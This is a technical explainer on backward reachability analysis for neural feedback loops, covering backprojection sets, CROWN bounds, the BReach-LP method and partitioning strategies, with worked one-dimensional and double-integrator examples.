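# Backward reachability analysis for neural feedback loops in linear and nonlinear systems

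## Which starting states lead to the unsafe region

A neural feedback loop is a physical system controlled by a neural network. At each time step, the network reads the system's state, such as the position and speed of a drone, and outputs a control, such as a thrust. The system moves to a new state and the cycle repeats. Engineers can usually derive safety guarantees for a classical controller, but the standard ways of training a neural network provide none, as Rober, Katz and colleagues point out in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022). A network that does well in tests can still react badly to a small change in its input.

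Simulation can expose failures but cannot rule them out, because each run follows one trajectory and there are infinitely many possible starting states. Reachability analysis works on whole sets of states at once. Forward analysis starts from the permitted starting states and computes every state the loop can reach later. Backward analysis starts from a region the loop must not enter, such as an obstacle, and computes the states from which the loop can enter it. If no permitted starting state lies in that set, the loop is safe for the number of steps studied. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) write in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that a forward set serves mainly to check one chosen worst-case starting set, whereas a backward set shows in general which states are guaranteed to be safe and which are not.

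### The loop, its limits and its target

Most of this literature treats time as a series of discrete steps. The next state is

x(t+1) = p(x(t), π(x(t))),

where x(t) is the list of numbers that describes the state at step t, π is the network, and p is the plant: the rule that gives the next state from the current state and the control u = π(x). A linear plant has the form x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + c, with known matrices A and B and a known vector c. It is convenient to write f(x) for p(x, π(x)), so that the plant and the network together become a single map from one state to the next. Backward analysis then amounts to finding the inputs of f that produce a given set of outputs.

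The feedforward network passes the state through a series of layers and outputs a control. Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and applies an activation function to each entry. The usual activation here is ReLU, the function max(0, z). The last layer has no activation function. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that the state space divides into regions, and within each region the control is a linear function of the state plus a constant.

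Three sets complete the problem definition. The control limits U are the set of controls the hardware permits. The operating region X is the bounded part of the state space that the analysis covers. The analysis works backward from the target set T, which is either an unsafe region to avoid or a goal to reach.

The choice of X matters because a target set alone does not show which earlier states are realistic. Rober and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that could hit an obstacle from positions across a very large area if the analysis allows very high speeds, even though the vehicle would never start at such speeds. An engineer who knows the realistic range can choose X to exclude those states. The result then covers only states inside X, so X has to contain every state the loop could really pass through on its way to the target.

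### Some control, or the network's control

Two different sets of earlier states come up throughout the subject. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, set them side by side for loops with a neural controller. The backreachable set contains the states from which some permitted control leads to the target, whatever the network would do:

R(T) = { x in X : p(x, u) is in T for some u in U }.

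The backprojection set contains the states from which the network's own control leads there:

P(T) = { x in X : p(x, π(x)) is in T }.

As long as the network respects the control limits, P(T) lies inside R(T). The definition of R(T) does not involve the network, so an engineer can compute this backreachable set for a controller that is a black box or does not exist yet. However, R(T) includes states from which only a very poor controller would hit the obstacle. For a network that is already trained, the relevant set is P(T).

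Both definitions go back one step. Applying the second one repeatedly gives P₁ = P(T), P₂ = P(P₁) and so on, where Pₖ contains the states that are in the target exactly k steps later. A state in Pₖ may be outside the target at other steps, since a loop can enter an obstacle at step three and leave it by step five. A proof of safety over N steps therefore needs a starting set that overlaps neither T nor any of P₁ to P_N. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) makes the same distinction in continuous time, using "reachable set" for arrival at a given moment and "reachable tube" for arrival at any moment up to it.

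The term "backward reachable set" has different meanings in different papers. Everett and colleagues use it for R(T), while Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, use it for sets of states that the network itself steers to the target. Readers comparing the two have to check which controls each definition allows.

### An example to solve by hand

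Take a system whose state is one number, with the plant x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) and the network

π(x) = −1 + ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1).

The network has one hidden layer with two ReLUs. The permitted controls and the target are both the interval [−1, 1], and the operating region is wide enough not to affect the result. The two ReLUs switch on at different points, so there are three cases.

| State | ReLU(x + 1) | ReLU(x − 1) | Control | Next state |
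|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | x − 1 |
| −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 | x + 1 | 0 | x | 2x |
| x ≥ 1 | x + 1 | x − 1 | 1 | x + 1 |

The control is x clipped to the interval [−1, 1]. Everett and colleagues similarly append two ReLUs in sequence to the end of a network to keep its output within the control limits.

The backreachable set R(T) contains every state x for which some control u in [−1, 1] puts x + u in the target T = [−1, 1]. From x = 2, the control u = −1 moves the state to 1, on the edge of the target. From any x > 2, no permitted control reaches the target. The same holds with the signs reversed, so R(T) = [−2, 2].

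We find the backprojection set by checking each row of the table. The next state is at most −2 if x ≤ −1 and at least 2 if x ≥ 1, so it is outside the target [−1, 1] in both cases. In the middle row, the next state is 2x, which lies in [−1, 1] exactly when x lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. Hence P₁ = [−0.5, 0.5].

Two steps back, the target is P₁. States in the outer rows still miss it, and in the middle row 2x must lie in [−0.5, 0.5], so P₂ = [−0.25, 0.25]. Each further step halves the interval again. The backreachable set instead grows by one unit on each side per step, reaching [−3, 3] after two. It is 4 times as wide as the exact backprojection set one step back and 12 times as wide two steps back.

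If the target is an obstacle and the loop may start anywhere in [1.2, 1.5], the control limits alone cannot show that the loop is safe, because all those starting states lie in the backreachable set. However, none of them lies in the obstacle or in any of the backprojection sets. The controller pushes the state away from zero, and the loop never enters the obstacle from there.

### Outer and inner approximations

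Rober and colleagues call the exact backprojection set computationally intractable for both linear and nonlinear plants because of the network in the loop. Practical methods mostly compute a set of simple shape instead, often a box, that either contains the true set (an outer approximation) or lies inside it (an inner approximation).

Proving that the loop avoids a region requires an outer approximation, which contains all of P. If the starting set does not overlap this approximation, it cannot overlap P. An outer approximation that is too large can cause a false alarm, but it cannot make an unsafe starting set look safe. Proving that the loop reaches a goal requires an inner approximation, which lies entirely within P, so any starting set inside it is also inside P. An inner approximation that is too small misses some good starting states but includes no bad ones.

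The example shows what goes wrong when the two are swapped. Suppose an analyst knows the network's output only to within 0.1. In the middle row of the table, the next state then lies between 2x − 0.1 and 2x + 0.1. The outer approximation, [−0.55, 0.55], is the set of states for which at least one value in that range falls in the target, and the inner approximation, [−0.45, 0.45], is the set for which every value does.

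The true loop takes the state 0.48 to 0.96, inside the obstacle, but 0.48 lies outside the inner approximation. An analyst who treated the inner set as the complete set of dangerous states would miss it. The outer approximation includes 0.53, which the true loop takes to 1.06, outside the obstacle. If the target were a goal instead of an obstacle, an analyst who relied on the outer set would wrongly conclude that the loop reaches the goal from 0.53.

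Rober and colleagues define the two approximations in general by replacing the network with a lower and an upper bound on its output, which a tool such as CROWN computes as linear functions of the state. The outer set contains the states from which some control between the bounds leads to the target, and the inner set contains those from which every such control does. When the target is an unsafe region, an inner set can be used to prove failure rather than safety, because the controller definitely fails from any permitted starting state inside it.

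### States that may reach the target and states that must

So far each state has had one successor, but wind, friction or an imprecise model can make the next state uncertain. If a disturbance w from a known set is added to the plant's dynamics, a state x has a set of possible successors, next(x), and "leads to the target" becomes ambiguous. Akinwande and colleagues distinguish two meanings. A state may reach the target T if next(x) overlaps T, so that at least one disturbance takes the loop there. A state must reach the target if next(x) lies entirely inside T, so that every disturbance does.

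With a disturbance w between −0.2 and 0.2 added to the example, the next state in the middle row is 2x + w. Some w puts it in the target [−1, 1] when |2x| is at most 1.2, so the states that may reach the target are [−0.6, 0.6]. Every w puts it there when |2x| is at most 0.8, so the states that must reach the target are [−0.4, 0.4]. Two steps before the target, the states that may reach it are [−0.4, 0.4] and those that must are [−0.1, 0.1]. Without the disturbance, both intervals would be [−0.25, 0.25].

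Avoiding a region requires the "may" set, because a single gust can cause a collision, while reaching a goal requires the "must" set. Neither set is easy to compute exactly, so Akinwande and colleagues follow the earlier rule and use an outer approximation of the "may" set for avoidance and an inner approximation of the "must" set for reaching a goal. A tighter bound on the network narrows the gap between the inner and outer approximations of a set, but the gap between the "may" and "must" sets is a property of the system, so more computation cannot remove it.

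### Why a network does not simply run backward

In classical systems, the backward problem is often the forward problem with time reversed. Mitchell states in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis* that forward and backward algorithms are interchangeable if the system has well-posed trajectories in reverse time. A neural controller can break this condition, and it makes the reverse computation hard even where the condition holds. Everett and colleagues name two obstacles.

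The first is the activation function. If a ReLU outputs 3, its input was 3, but if it outputs 0, its input could have been zero or any negative number, so a set passed backward through it can become unbounded in one layer. In the example, every state from 1 upward produces the control 1, so knowing that control narrows the state only to a half-line.

The second obstacle is that the weight matrices often have no inverse, because they are singular or not square. The last layer of the example takes the two hidden values h₁ and h₂ and outputs −1 + h₁ − h₂. The control is 0 whenever h₁ − h₂ = 1, which holds for (1, 0), (2, 1), (3, 2) and infinitely many other pairs. Of these, only (1, 0) comes from a state, x = 0. The pair (2, 1) would need x = 1 for its first entry and x = 2 for its second. A layer-by-layer inversion therefore yields many candidates that no state produces, and must use the earlier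 layers to rule them out.

Even a perfect inverse of the network would not be enough to find the states that lead to the target. The state affects the loop both through the network and directly through the plant, so the controls that lead to the target depend on the current state. For example, only the control −1 reaches the target from x = 2, while any permitted control reaches it from x = 0. The analysis therefore has to consider the state and control jointly.

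Albool and Shoukry (2026), in *BernBRS*, observe that the true backward set is often non-convex and disconnected because several inputs of a network can share an output. A network with a single ReLU can produce such a set. If the plant is still x + u, with larger controls allowed, and the network outputs 2·ReLU(−x), the next state is |x|. The target [1, 2] then has the backprojection set [−2, −1] ∪ [1, 2]. The smallest interval containing both pieces is [−2, 2], and half of it consists of states that never reach the target. Time reversal also fails here, because the state 1.5 has two predecessors, 1.5 and −1.5.

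Some researchers have designed networks that are invertible by construction, or have trained ordinary networks to be nearly invertible. Rober and colleagues object that relying on such networks would greatly narrow the class of controllers that can be analysed. Their methods use the network only in the forward direction. They describe the states, controls and next states with constraints, require the next state to lie in the target, and use an optimisation solver to find the smallest and largest value of each state variable that satisfies these constraints.

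A linear program (LP) minimises or maximises a linear function under linear constraints, and solvers handle large ones quickly. Two LPs find the backreachable set in the example. Maximising x subject to −1 ≤ x + u ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ u ≤ 1 gives 2, and minimising x under the same constraints gives −2. For a state with n variables, 2n LPs give the tightest box around the backreachable set, provided that the plant is linear and linear inequalities describe the target, the control limits and the operating region.

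A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. It can represent a ReLU network exactly by using one variable per ReLU, restricted to 0 or 1, to indicate whether that ReLU is off or on. The solver then has to search through combinations of these values. The example has two ReLUs, and the three combinations that occur are the rows of the table. The derivation of P₁ above was this search done by hand. With k ReLUs that may each be on or off, there are up to 2ᵏ combinations, so solving a MILP may take exponential time.

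### From pursuit games to neural controllers

The idea of working back from an unsafe region is older than neural controllers. In *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005) treated the problem as a game between two players, one choosing input a to keep the system out of the target and the other choosing input b to drive it in. Their example is a pair of aircraft that must stay at least five miles apart. The target is the set of positions in which they are closer than that, and the backward set is the set from which the pursuing aircraft can force a conflict whatever the other does. The backward set extends many miles ahead of an aircraft and hardly at all behind it. Where the rules had to favour one player, Mitchell and colleagues favoured the pursuer, since that errs towards a larger unsafe set.

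To compute the set, one chooses a function g(x) that is zero or negative exactly on the target, such as the signed distance to its edge. In the version that Bansal and colleagues present for arrival at exactly time 0, a value function V(t, x) then solves the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation

∂V/∂t + max over a, min over b of [ ∇V · F(x, a, b) ] = 0, with V(0, x) = g(x),

where F gives the system's rate of change. The states with V(t, x) ≤ 0 are the ones from which b can force the system into the target. The method copes with nonlinear systems, disturbances and sets of any shape. Its weakness is cost. The standard solvers put a grid over the state space, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. For Mitchell and colleagues, systems of one to three dimensions were fast enough for interactive use, while four or five were slow but feasible.

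Learned value functions have since raised that limit. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports accurate results on benchmark problems of up to 80 dimensions. However, a learned value function is only an approximation, and its errors can lead to unsafe states being classified as safe. *ConDR* (2026) describes how this happens when an error raises the learned value above the true one, and concludes that such a function needs extra protection before it controls a real system.

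The game also differs from the trained-network problem because it assumes the best possible control input, which the network usually does not produce. In the one-dimensional example without disturbances, x = 0 is the only state from which every permitted control leads into the target [−1, 1], so the best controller can avoid the target from every other state. Under the given network, the system is still in the target one step later from anywhere in [−0.5, 0.5]. A safety proof for that network has to use this larger set.

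Researchers began computing the set of states that lead to the unsafe region for neural feedback loops around 2021. Everett and colleagues derived inner approximations for linear plants, which suit goal regions. Other groups computed exact sets for ReLU networks that model the dynamics themselves, or first rounded the network's input to a finite grid of values, which changes the network's behaviour. Rober and colleagues then computed outer approximations over several steps for linear and nonlinear plants and for networks with continuous outputs. They certified a system with six state variables. By 2023, further methods had tightened the outer approximations for linear plants by repeatedly shrinking the region under study.

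In 2026, there are still far fewer backward methods than forward ones. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) lists several forward tools for nonlinear loops, including CORA, POLAR, immrax and OvertPoly, but still calls scalability the central obstacle. The FABRIC paper attributes the neglect of backward methods partly to the poor scaling of known techniques. It adds that most of these techniques cover only linear plants, and it had only one earlier tool available for comparing inner sets for nonlinear plants. Albool and Shoukry repeated the point about neglect in November 2026.

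*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) extends forward and backward analysis to feedback loops whose controllers have internal memory. Earlier reachability work on such controllers analyzed the network in isolation, and only forward.

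## One step back through a linear plant

Tools that bound a neural network work forward: they take a region of inputs and return bounds on the outputs. Backward analysis has no such region to start from, because the inputs that lead to the target are what it is looking for. Rober, Everett and How (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, break this circle with the control limits. Their method, BReach-LP, applies to plants of the form x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + c and has three stages:

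1. Ignore the network and put a box around the backreachable set.
2. Bound the network's output over that box with CROWN.
3. Put a smaller box around the states from which some control between those bounds leads to the target.

Everett and colleagues had already used the first two stages of BReach-LP in 2021 to compute inner approximations. The third stage gives an outer approximation instead.

### A box around the backreachable set

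The method uses linear programs, so linear inequalities must describe the target T, the control limits U and the operating region X. The analyst can enclose a curved or nonconvex obstacle in a convex polytope. This enlarges the target, which may add false alarms but cannot make the analysis miss a dangerous state.

For each state variable x_k, two LPs find

low_k = minimum of x_k and high_k = maximum of x_k

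over all pairs (x, u) that satisfy

- A x + B u + c is in T,
- u is in U,
- x is in X.

For a state with n variables, the 2n results define R_box, the smallest box that contains R(T). (In the equations that Rober and his coauthors published, the symbols for the lower and upper bounds are the wrong way round. Their algorithm listings have them right.)

The 2022 conference paper leaves out the third constraint. Rober and colleagues add it in the journal article that followed, and it is necessary for some plants. If A d = 0 for some nonzero direction d, adding any multiple of d to the state leaves the next state unchanged. Without X, the box would then be infinitely long, and CROWN would have no bounded region to work on.

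In the one-dimensional example, R(T) is already an interval, so R_box = [−2, 2].

### Two lines for each ReLU

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN to certify how far someone could alter an image before a classifier might change its label. Finding the exact distance is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and the exact solver Reluplex could take several hours on a network with 300 neurons. CROWN instead computes a guaranteed lower bound on the distance, which took about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons. BReach-LP uses the same calculation, with a box of states in place of the neighbourhood of an image.

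CROWN encloses each activation function between two straight lines. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l and r. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU outputs z, and if r ≤ 0, it outputs 0. The function is linear in both cases, so the two lines coincide and the bounds are exact. Approximation is necessary only when l < 0 < r, because the interval then contains the bend at zero.

In that case, the upper line joins the two ends of the graph:

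r (z − l) / (r − l).

For the lower line, any a·z with a between 0 and 1 stays below the graph. CROWN sets a = 1 if r ≥ |l| and a = 0 otherwise. This choice minimises the area between the lower line and the graph, which is

(a l² + (1 − a) r²) / 2.

The area changes linearly with a, so its minimum is at one end of the range, at a = 1 when r is larger than |l| and at a = 0 when r is smaller.

The network in the example is π(x) = −1 + ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1). Over R_box = [−2, 2], both of its ReLUs can be on or off, and they receive different lower lines:

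| | ReLU(x + 1) | ReLU(x − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Range of its input | −1 to 3 | −3 to 1 |
| Upper line | 0.75x + 1.5 | 0.25x + 0.5 |
| Lower line | x + 1 | 0 |

### From single ReLUs to the whole network

To bound the network's output from above, CROWN replaces each ReLU that has a positive weight by its upper line and each ReLU that has a negative weight by its lower line. For a lower bound it does the reverse. In the example, the first ReLU has weight +1 and the second has weight −1, so

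π(x) ≤ −1 + (0.75x + 1.5) − 0 = 0.75x + 0.5,

π(x) ≥ −1 + (x + 1) − (0.25x + 0.5) = 0.75x − 0.5.

At x = 0, for example, the network outputs 0 and the bounds are −0.5 and 0.5.

A deeper network needs the same substitution several times. CROWN starts at the output and replaces the activations of the last hidden layer with lines, which leaves an expression that is linear in the previous layer. It then multiplies out the weights, checks the signs of the new coefficients, and substitutes again until only the state x remains.

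The lines for any layer depend on the range of that layer's inputs, so CROWN must process the layers in order, starting with the first. It bounds each neuron's input by a linear function of x, then takes the largest and smallest values of that function over the box. This requires no solver, because a linear function g·x + d reaches its maximum over a box at a corner, where its value is g·(centre) + d plus the sum over k of |g_k| times half the box's width in direction k. Because every layer needs its own pass back to the input, the running time for m layers of n neurons grows as m²n³.

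The final result is a pair of linear bounds for each control variable. In matrix form,

Φx + β ≤ π(x) ≤ Ψx + α for every x in R_box.

Rober and colleagues allow any activation function that CROWN can handle, meaning any function that two lines can enclose over a known interval. Zhang and colleagues derive these lines for ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and arctan, and note that leaky ReLU, ELU and softplus can be treated similarly. For positive inputs, tanh is concave, so a chord between the endpoints lies below the curve and any tangent lies above it. For negative inputs, these positions are reversed. If the interval includes zero, the upper line usually starts at the curve's left endpoint and touches the curve at a point to the right of zero, which a binary search finds. The lower line mirrors it. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, curved activations took about 20% more computation than ReLU.

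### The second round of linear programs

The last stage again minimises and maximises each x_k, but now the control has to lie between the network's bounds:

- A x + B u + c is in T,
- Φx + β ≤ u ≤ Ψx + α,
- x is in R_box.

The results define P_box, the outer approximation of the backprojection set P(T). If no pair (x, u) satisfies the constraints, P(T) is empty, so the loop cannot enter the target at the next step from any state in the operating region.

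One step takes 4n LPs, or 24 for a system with six state variables. The only unknowns in each LP are the state and the control. The size of the LPs does not depend on the number of neurons, because CROWN has already reduced the network to two inequalities per control variable. A larger network does affect CROWN's running time and, often, the tightness of its bounds.

In the example, the constraints are

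−1 ≤ x + u ≤ 1, 0.75x − 0.5 ≤ u ≤ 0.75x + 0.5, −2 ≤ x ≤ 2.

Maximizing x subject to x + u ≤ 1 requires the smallest available control, u = 0.75x − 0.5. The constraint becomes 1.75x − 0.5 ≤ 1, so x ≤ 6/7. By symmetry the minimum is −6/7, so P_box = [−6/7, 6/7], or about [−0.86, 0.86].

The exact set is [−0.5, 0.5], so the approximation is about 71% too wide. At x = 0.7, the bounds allow any control from 0.025 to 1.025. The control 0.1 would move the state to 0.8, inside the target, so 0.7 belongs to P_box. But the real network outputs 0.7, which moves the state to 1.4, outside the target.

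The approximation is still tight enough to prove that the loop cannot go from the starting set [1.2, 1.5] into the obstacle in one step, because that set lies entirely outside P_box. The control limits alone were not enough to prove this.

An alternative is to cut R_box into cells and use forward analysis to check which cells can reach the target. Rober and colleagues chose LPs because the forward approach works well only if the cuts follow the boundaries between the network's different behaviours, which are hard to locate. An LP can exclude part of a cell, whereas a forward check accepts or rejects the whole cell.

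### Why the box contains every dangerous state

Take any state x in P(T) and let u = π(x) be the network's control there. The proof that x lies in P_box follows the three stages:

1. By the definition of P(T), x is in X and A x + B u + c is in T. The network respects the control limits, so u is in U. The pair (x, u) therefore satisfies the constraints of the first LPs, and x lies in R_box.
2. CROWN's bounds hold everywhere in R_box, so Φx + β ≤ u ≤ Ψx + α.
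3. The pair (x, u) therefore satisfies the constraints of the last LPs as well. Each x_k lies between the minimum and maximum that those LPs find, so x lies in P_box.

The order of the stages matters to the proof because CROWN's bounds may fail outside the region for which it computed them. That region must therefore already contain every state in P(T).

The first step of the proof depends on the network's output staying within U. Suppose that the next state is x + u, the target and the control limits are both [−1, 1], and the network outputs −x. From x = 5 it outputs −5, which would take the state to 0, inside the target, but the analysis misses this state because R_box is only [−2, 2]. If the hardware limits the control to −1, the state moves to 4 and there is no danger, but the analyst should then analyse the network together with that limit.

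The two ReLUs that Everett and colleagues append to a network provide such a cut-off. If v is the original output and the limits are u_min and u_max, the extended network outputs

u_max − ReLU(u_max − u_min − ReLU(v − u_min)).

This equals v when v is between the limits and the nearer limit otherwise. The paper recommends using a = 0 for the lower lines of these two extra ReLUs, because CROWN's usual rule could produce bounds beyond the control limits. The drawback of the extension is that CROWN has to approximate two more ReLUs per control variable.

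### Where the extra width comes from

Rober and colleagues name two sources of error for linear plants: the relaxation of the network and the box shape of the sets. In the one-dimensional example, the true set is an interval, which is already a box, so all of the error comes from the relaxation. Its size depends on how the bounds are chosen:

| Bounds on the network over [−2, 2] | Resulting one-step set |
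|---|---|
| Constants, −1 and 1 | [−2, 2] |
| Lines with equal slopes for each ReLU | [−7/6, 7/6] |
| CROWN's lines | [−6/7, 6/7] |
| The best possible pair of lines | [−4/5, 4/5] |
| The network itself | [−1/2, 1/2] |

The constants are the network's true minimum and maximum over the box, but they equal the control limits, so they rule out no additional controls. They allow the control −1 at x = 2, where the network outputs 1. Bounds that vary with the state exclude such combinations of state and control.

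The second row uses the rule of Fast-Lin, an earlier method that gives the upper and lower lines of each ReLU the same slope. The bounds on the network become 0.5x − 0.75 and 0.5x + 0.75, which are 1.5 times as far apart as CROWN's. In experiments on image classifiers, Zhang and colleagues found that being able to choose the lower slope, as CROWN does, increased certified distances by up to 26%.

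CROWN's bounds are still slightly loose because it treats the two ReLUs separately. The tightest lines around the whole network are (2x − 1)/3 and (2x + 1)/3, which give [−4/5, 4/5]. The network's graph has two bends, so no single pair of lines over [−2, 2] can give a smaller interval. Shrinking it further requires a smaller region or more than one pair of lines.

The size of the region depends on the control limits, even when the network's outputs stay well inside them. Setting U to [−3, 3] in the example, with the network unchanged, enlarges R_box to [−4, 4] and loosens CROWN's bounds to 0.625x − 1.5 and 0.625x + 1.5. P_box then becomes [−20/13, 20/13], or about [−1.54, 1.54]. This interval contains the starting set [1.2, 1.5], so the safety proof fails even though the loop behaves exactly as before.

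The box shape starts to matter with two or more state variables. Consider a double integrator, a standard test model that Rober and colleagues also use. Its state consists of a position s and a velocity v, and a control u changes them to

s + v + 0.5u and v + u.

Suppose the target is the square where position s and velocity v both lie between −1 and 1, and the controller always outputs 0, so the relaxation is exact. The states that lead to the target satisfy |v| ≤ 1 and |s + v| ≤ 1 and form a parallelogram of area 4. The smallest box around it, |s| ≤ 2 and |v| ≤ 1, has area 8. Half of the box therefore consists of states that do not lead to the target, such as the corner s = 2, v = 1, which leads to position 3.

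The two errors also reinforce each other, because the first stage uses a box too. If the double integrator's control limits are [−1, 1], the backreachable set has area 10 and R_box has area 20. CROWN's bounds must then hold over twice the necessary area, which makes them looser for most networks.

### What later methods kept and changed

Most of the improvements since 2022 address these two errors. The 2022 paper already allows the user to split R_box and relax the network over each piece, and the journal article gives a more careful way to choose the splits. *DRIP* (2022) starts from the same backreachable set but repeats the relaxation over the result as it shrinks. It also replaces the boxes with polytopes, which can have slanted sides. Akinwande and colleagues extend this kind of repeated refinement to nonlinear plants. In *BReach-LP* (2023), a master's-level account of the approach at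 MIT, Rober uses the name for a family of four variants and proves each one sound.

*A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) still uses the basic construction, finding its outer box with one minimisation and one maximisation per state variable, but its plants are nonlinear, so it has to replace the LPs with harder problems. For a linear plant with a ReLU controller, *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2025) avoids both errors by computing the exact one-step set, using a set representation that can describe non-convex shapes.

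## Tighter bounds by splitting and shrinking the region

CROWN's bounds are usually tighter over a smaller region, because fewer ReLUs can switch between off and on inside it. Suppose the input of a ReLU lies between l and r, with l < 0 < r. The upper line is furthest from the graph at the bend, where the gap is

r |l| / (r + |l|).

The first ReLU of the one-dimensional example has inputs between −1 and 3 over R_box = [−2, 2], so the gap is 0.75. Over [−2, 0], the inputs lie between −1 and 1 and the gap falls to 0.5. Over [0, 2], they lie between 1 and 3, so the ReLU is always on and the gap is zero.

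In a deeper network, a smaller region helps at every layer, because the input ranges of later layers depend on the bounds for earlier ones.

An analyst can obtain smaller regions by cutting R_box into cells and analysing each separately, or by replacing R_box with a smaller set that provably still contains every state leading to the target.

### Cutting the region into a grid

In their 2022 conference paper, Rober and colleagues divide R_box into a uniform grid of cells. For each cell, the algorithm runs CROWN over that cell alone, then solves the second round of LPs with the state restricted to the cell. The outer approximation is the union of the resulting boxes. Every state that leads to the target lies in at least one cell, and CROWN's bounds hold there, so the union contains all such states.

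In the example, a single cut at zero tightens the bounds. Over [0, 2], the first ReLU is always on and the second has inputs between −1 and 1, so CROWN's lower bound on the network is x/2. The next state is therefore at least 1.5x, which can be in the target only if x ≤ 2/3. The other half is symmetric, so the union of the two results is [−2/3, 2/3].

More cells do not always give a better result:

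| Equal cells in [−2, 2] | Outer approximation |
|---|---|
| 1 | [−0.86, 0.86] |
| 2 | [−0.67, 0.67] |
| 3 | [−0.5, 0.5] (exact) |
| 4 | [−0.5, 0.5] (exact) |
| 5 | [−0.51, 0.51] |

The network's graph bends at −1 and 1. With three cells, the middle one runs from −2/3 to 2/3 and contains neither bend, so the bounds there are exact. The outer two contain the bends, but even the relaxed constraints rule out every state in them. With five cells, the cell from 0.4 to 1.2 contains both a bend and some states that lead to the target, so a small error returns.

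With two or more state variables, splitting can also reduce the error from the box shape. For the double integrator whose controller always outputs 0, the true set has area 4 and the box around it has area 8. Splitting this box at v = 0 and shrinking each half gives two boxes of area 3, for a total of 6. This gain lasts only if the analysis keeps the two boxes separate.

The drawback of a grid is the number of cells. Cutting each of n state variables into k intervals creates kⁿ cells, many of which may be far from any state that leads to the target.

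### Using samples to choose the cuts

The journal article by Rober and colleagues replaces the grid with guided partitioning, which makes most of its cuts where they can still change the answer:

1. Start with R_box as the only cell.
2. Draw random states from R_box, simulate the loop from each one, and keep those that reach the target. Put a box Q around them.
3. Take the cell furthest from Q, adding up the distances along all the coordinates. If it contains successful samples, cut it so that they all end up on the same side. Otherwise, cut it in half.
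4. Check whether each new cell contains any state that satisfies the constraints on the plant, the relaxed network and the target. If it contains none, do not split it again. Also stop splitting cells below a minimum volume.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the number of cells reaches a chosen budget or no remaining cell is worth splitting.

The algorithm then runs CROWN and the LPs on the cells. It does not need to split Q, because it returns a box, and any box that contains every successful sample also contains Q.

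Random sampling does not make the method unsound, because the samples affect only where R_box is cut, and the cells still cover all of it. If the sampling misses some states that lead to the target, the cuts may be less useful, but the result is still an outer approximation. Using Q itself as the region for CROWN would be unsound, since the target may be reachable from states outside Q.

In the example, suppose the successful samples range from −0.48 to 0.48 and the first two cuts fall at those points. The bounds are exact in the middle cell, and the outer cells extend the result only to about [−0.51, 0.51]. Halving each outer cell gives two distant cells from which the target is unreachable and two nearby cells that tighten the result to about [−0.504, 0.504].

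Rober and colleagues also skip LPs that cannot change the answer. The algorithm builds its final box cell by cell. Suppose the box already extends to s = 3 in the position coordinate s, and the next cell ends at s = 2. Maximising s over that cell cannot extend the box, so the algorithm skips that LP, though it may still need the LPs for the other directions.

They compared the two ways of splitting on the double integrator over five steps, using a controller with two hidden layers of five ReLUs. They measured the error as the excess area of the final box relative to the smallest box around the true set, which they estimated by simulation. A grid of 100 by 100 cells served as the benchmark for the lowest error this kind of splitting can reach. Guided partitioning reached that error in about 2 seconds, while a uniform 12 by 12 grid had not reached it after 5 seconds. Much of the computation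 time for the finer grids went to cells far from the true set, in areas that guided partitioning left largely uncut.

### Six state variables

Guided partitioning had a much larger advantage on a linearised quadrotor, modelled as three double integrators, one for each direction in space. The six state variables are three positions and three velocities. Rober and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 20 ReLUs to steer around an obstacle, and placed the starting set about five units in front of the obstacle.

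They timed four versions of the analysis, adding one improvement at a time:

| Version | Runtime | Speed-up from the last change |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform grid | 3,796 s | – |
| + parametric programming | 2,064 s | 1.8 times |
| + LP skipping | 1,365 s | 1.5 times |
| Guided partitioning instead of the grid | 28 s | 49 times |

The LPs have the same structure in every cell and differ only in their coefficients, so parametric programming lets the software prepare the problem once and then substitute each cell's coefficients. On the double integrator, parametric programming and LP skipping together reduced the runtime of HyBReach-LP, the article's main algorithm for linear plants, from 2.24 to 0.84 seconds.

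The uniform grid needed five intervals per state variable to prove safety, or 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. Guided partitioning was limited to 750 cells, about a twentieth as many. The 49-fold speed-up is for guided partitioning combined with the other two improvements, because Rober and colleagues did not time it without them.

The proof needed only one backward step because the first outer approximation lay entirely inside the target. Every state that can enter the target in one step is therefore already in it, so the loop can never enter from outside as long as it stays within the operating region. The target in this test also limited each velocity to between −1 and 1, so the proof covers collisions at those speeds. It would cover faster collisions only if the operating region excluded those speeds.

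### Splitting the target as well

Even at its best, guided partitioning left some error on the double integrator. Rober, Everett and colleagues (2022), in *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops*, trace this error to the later steps of the analysis. To find states two steps before the target, the LPs need bounds on the network at both steps. Each cell has its own tight bounds at the earlier step, but at the later step the state could be anywhere in the set already computed, so the LPs use a single pair of linear bounds for that whole set. Partitioning the earlier region more finely doesn't tighten this pair.

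The HyBReach-LP⁺ algorithm also splits the target. It runs the whole backward analysis for each piece and takes the union of the results. A smaller target tends to have smaller backprojection sets at every step, so the bounds that the LPs reuse are tighter as well.

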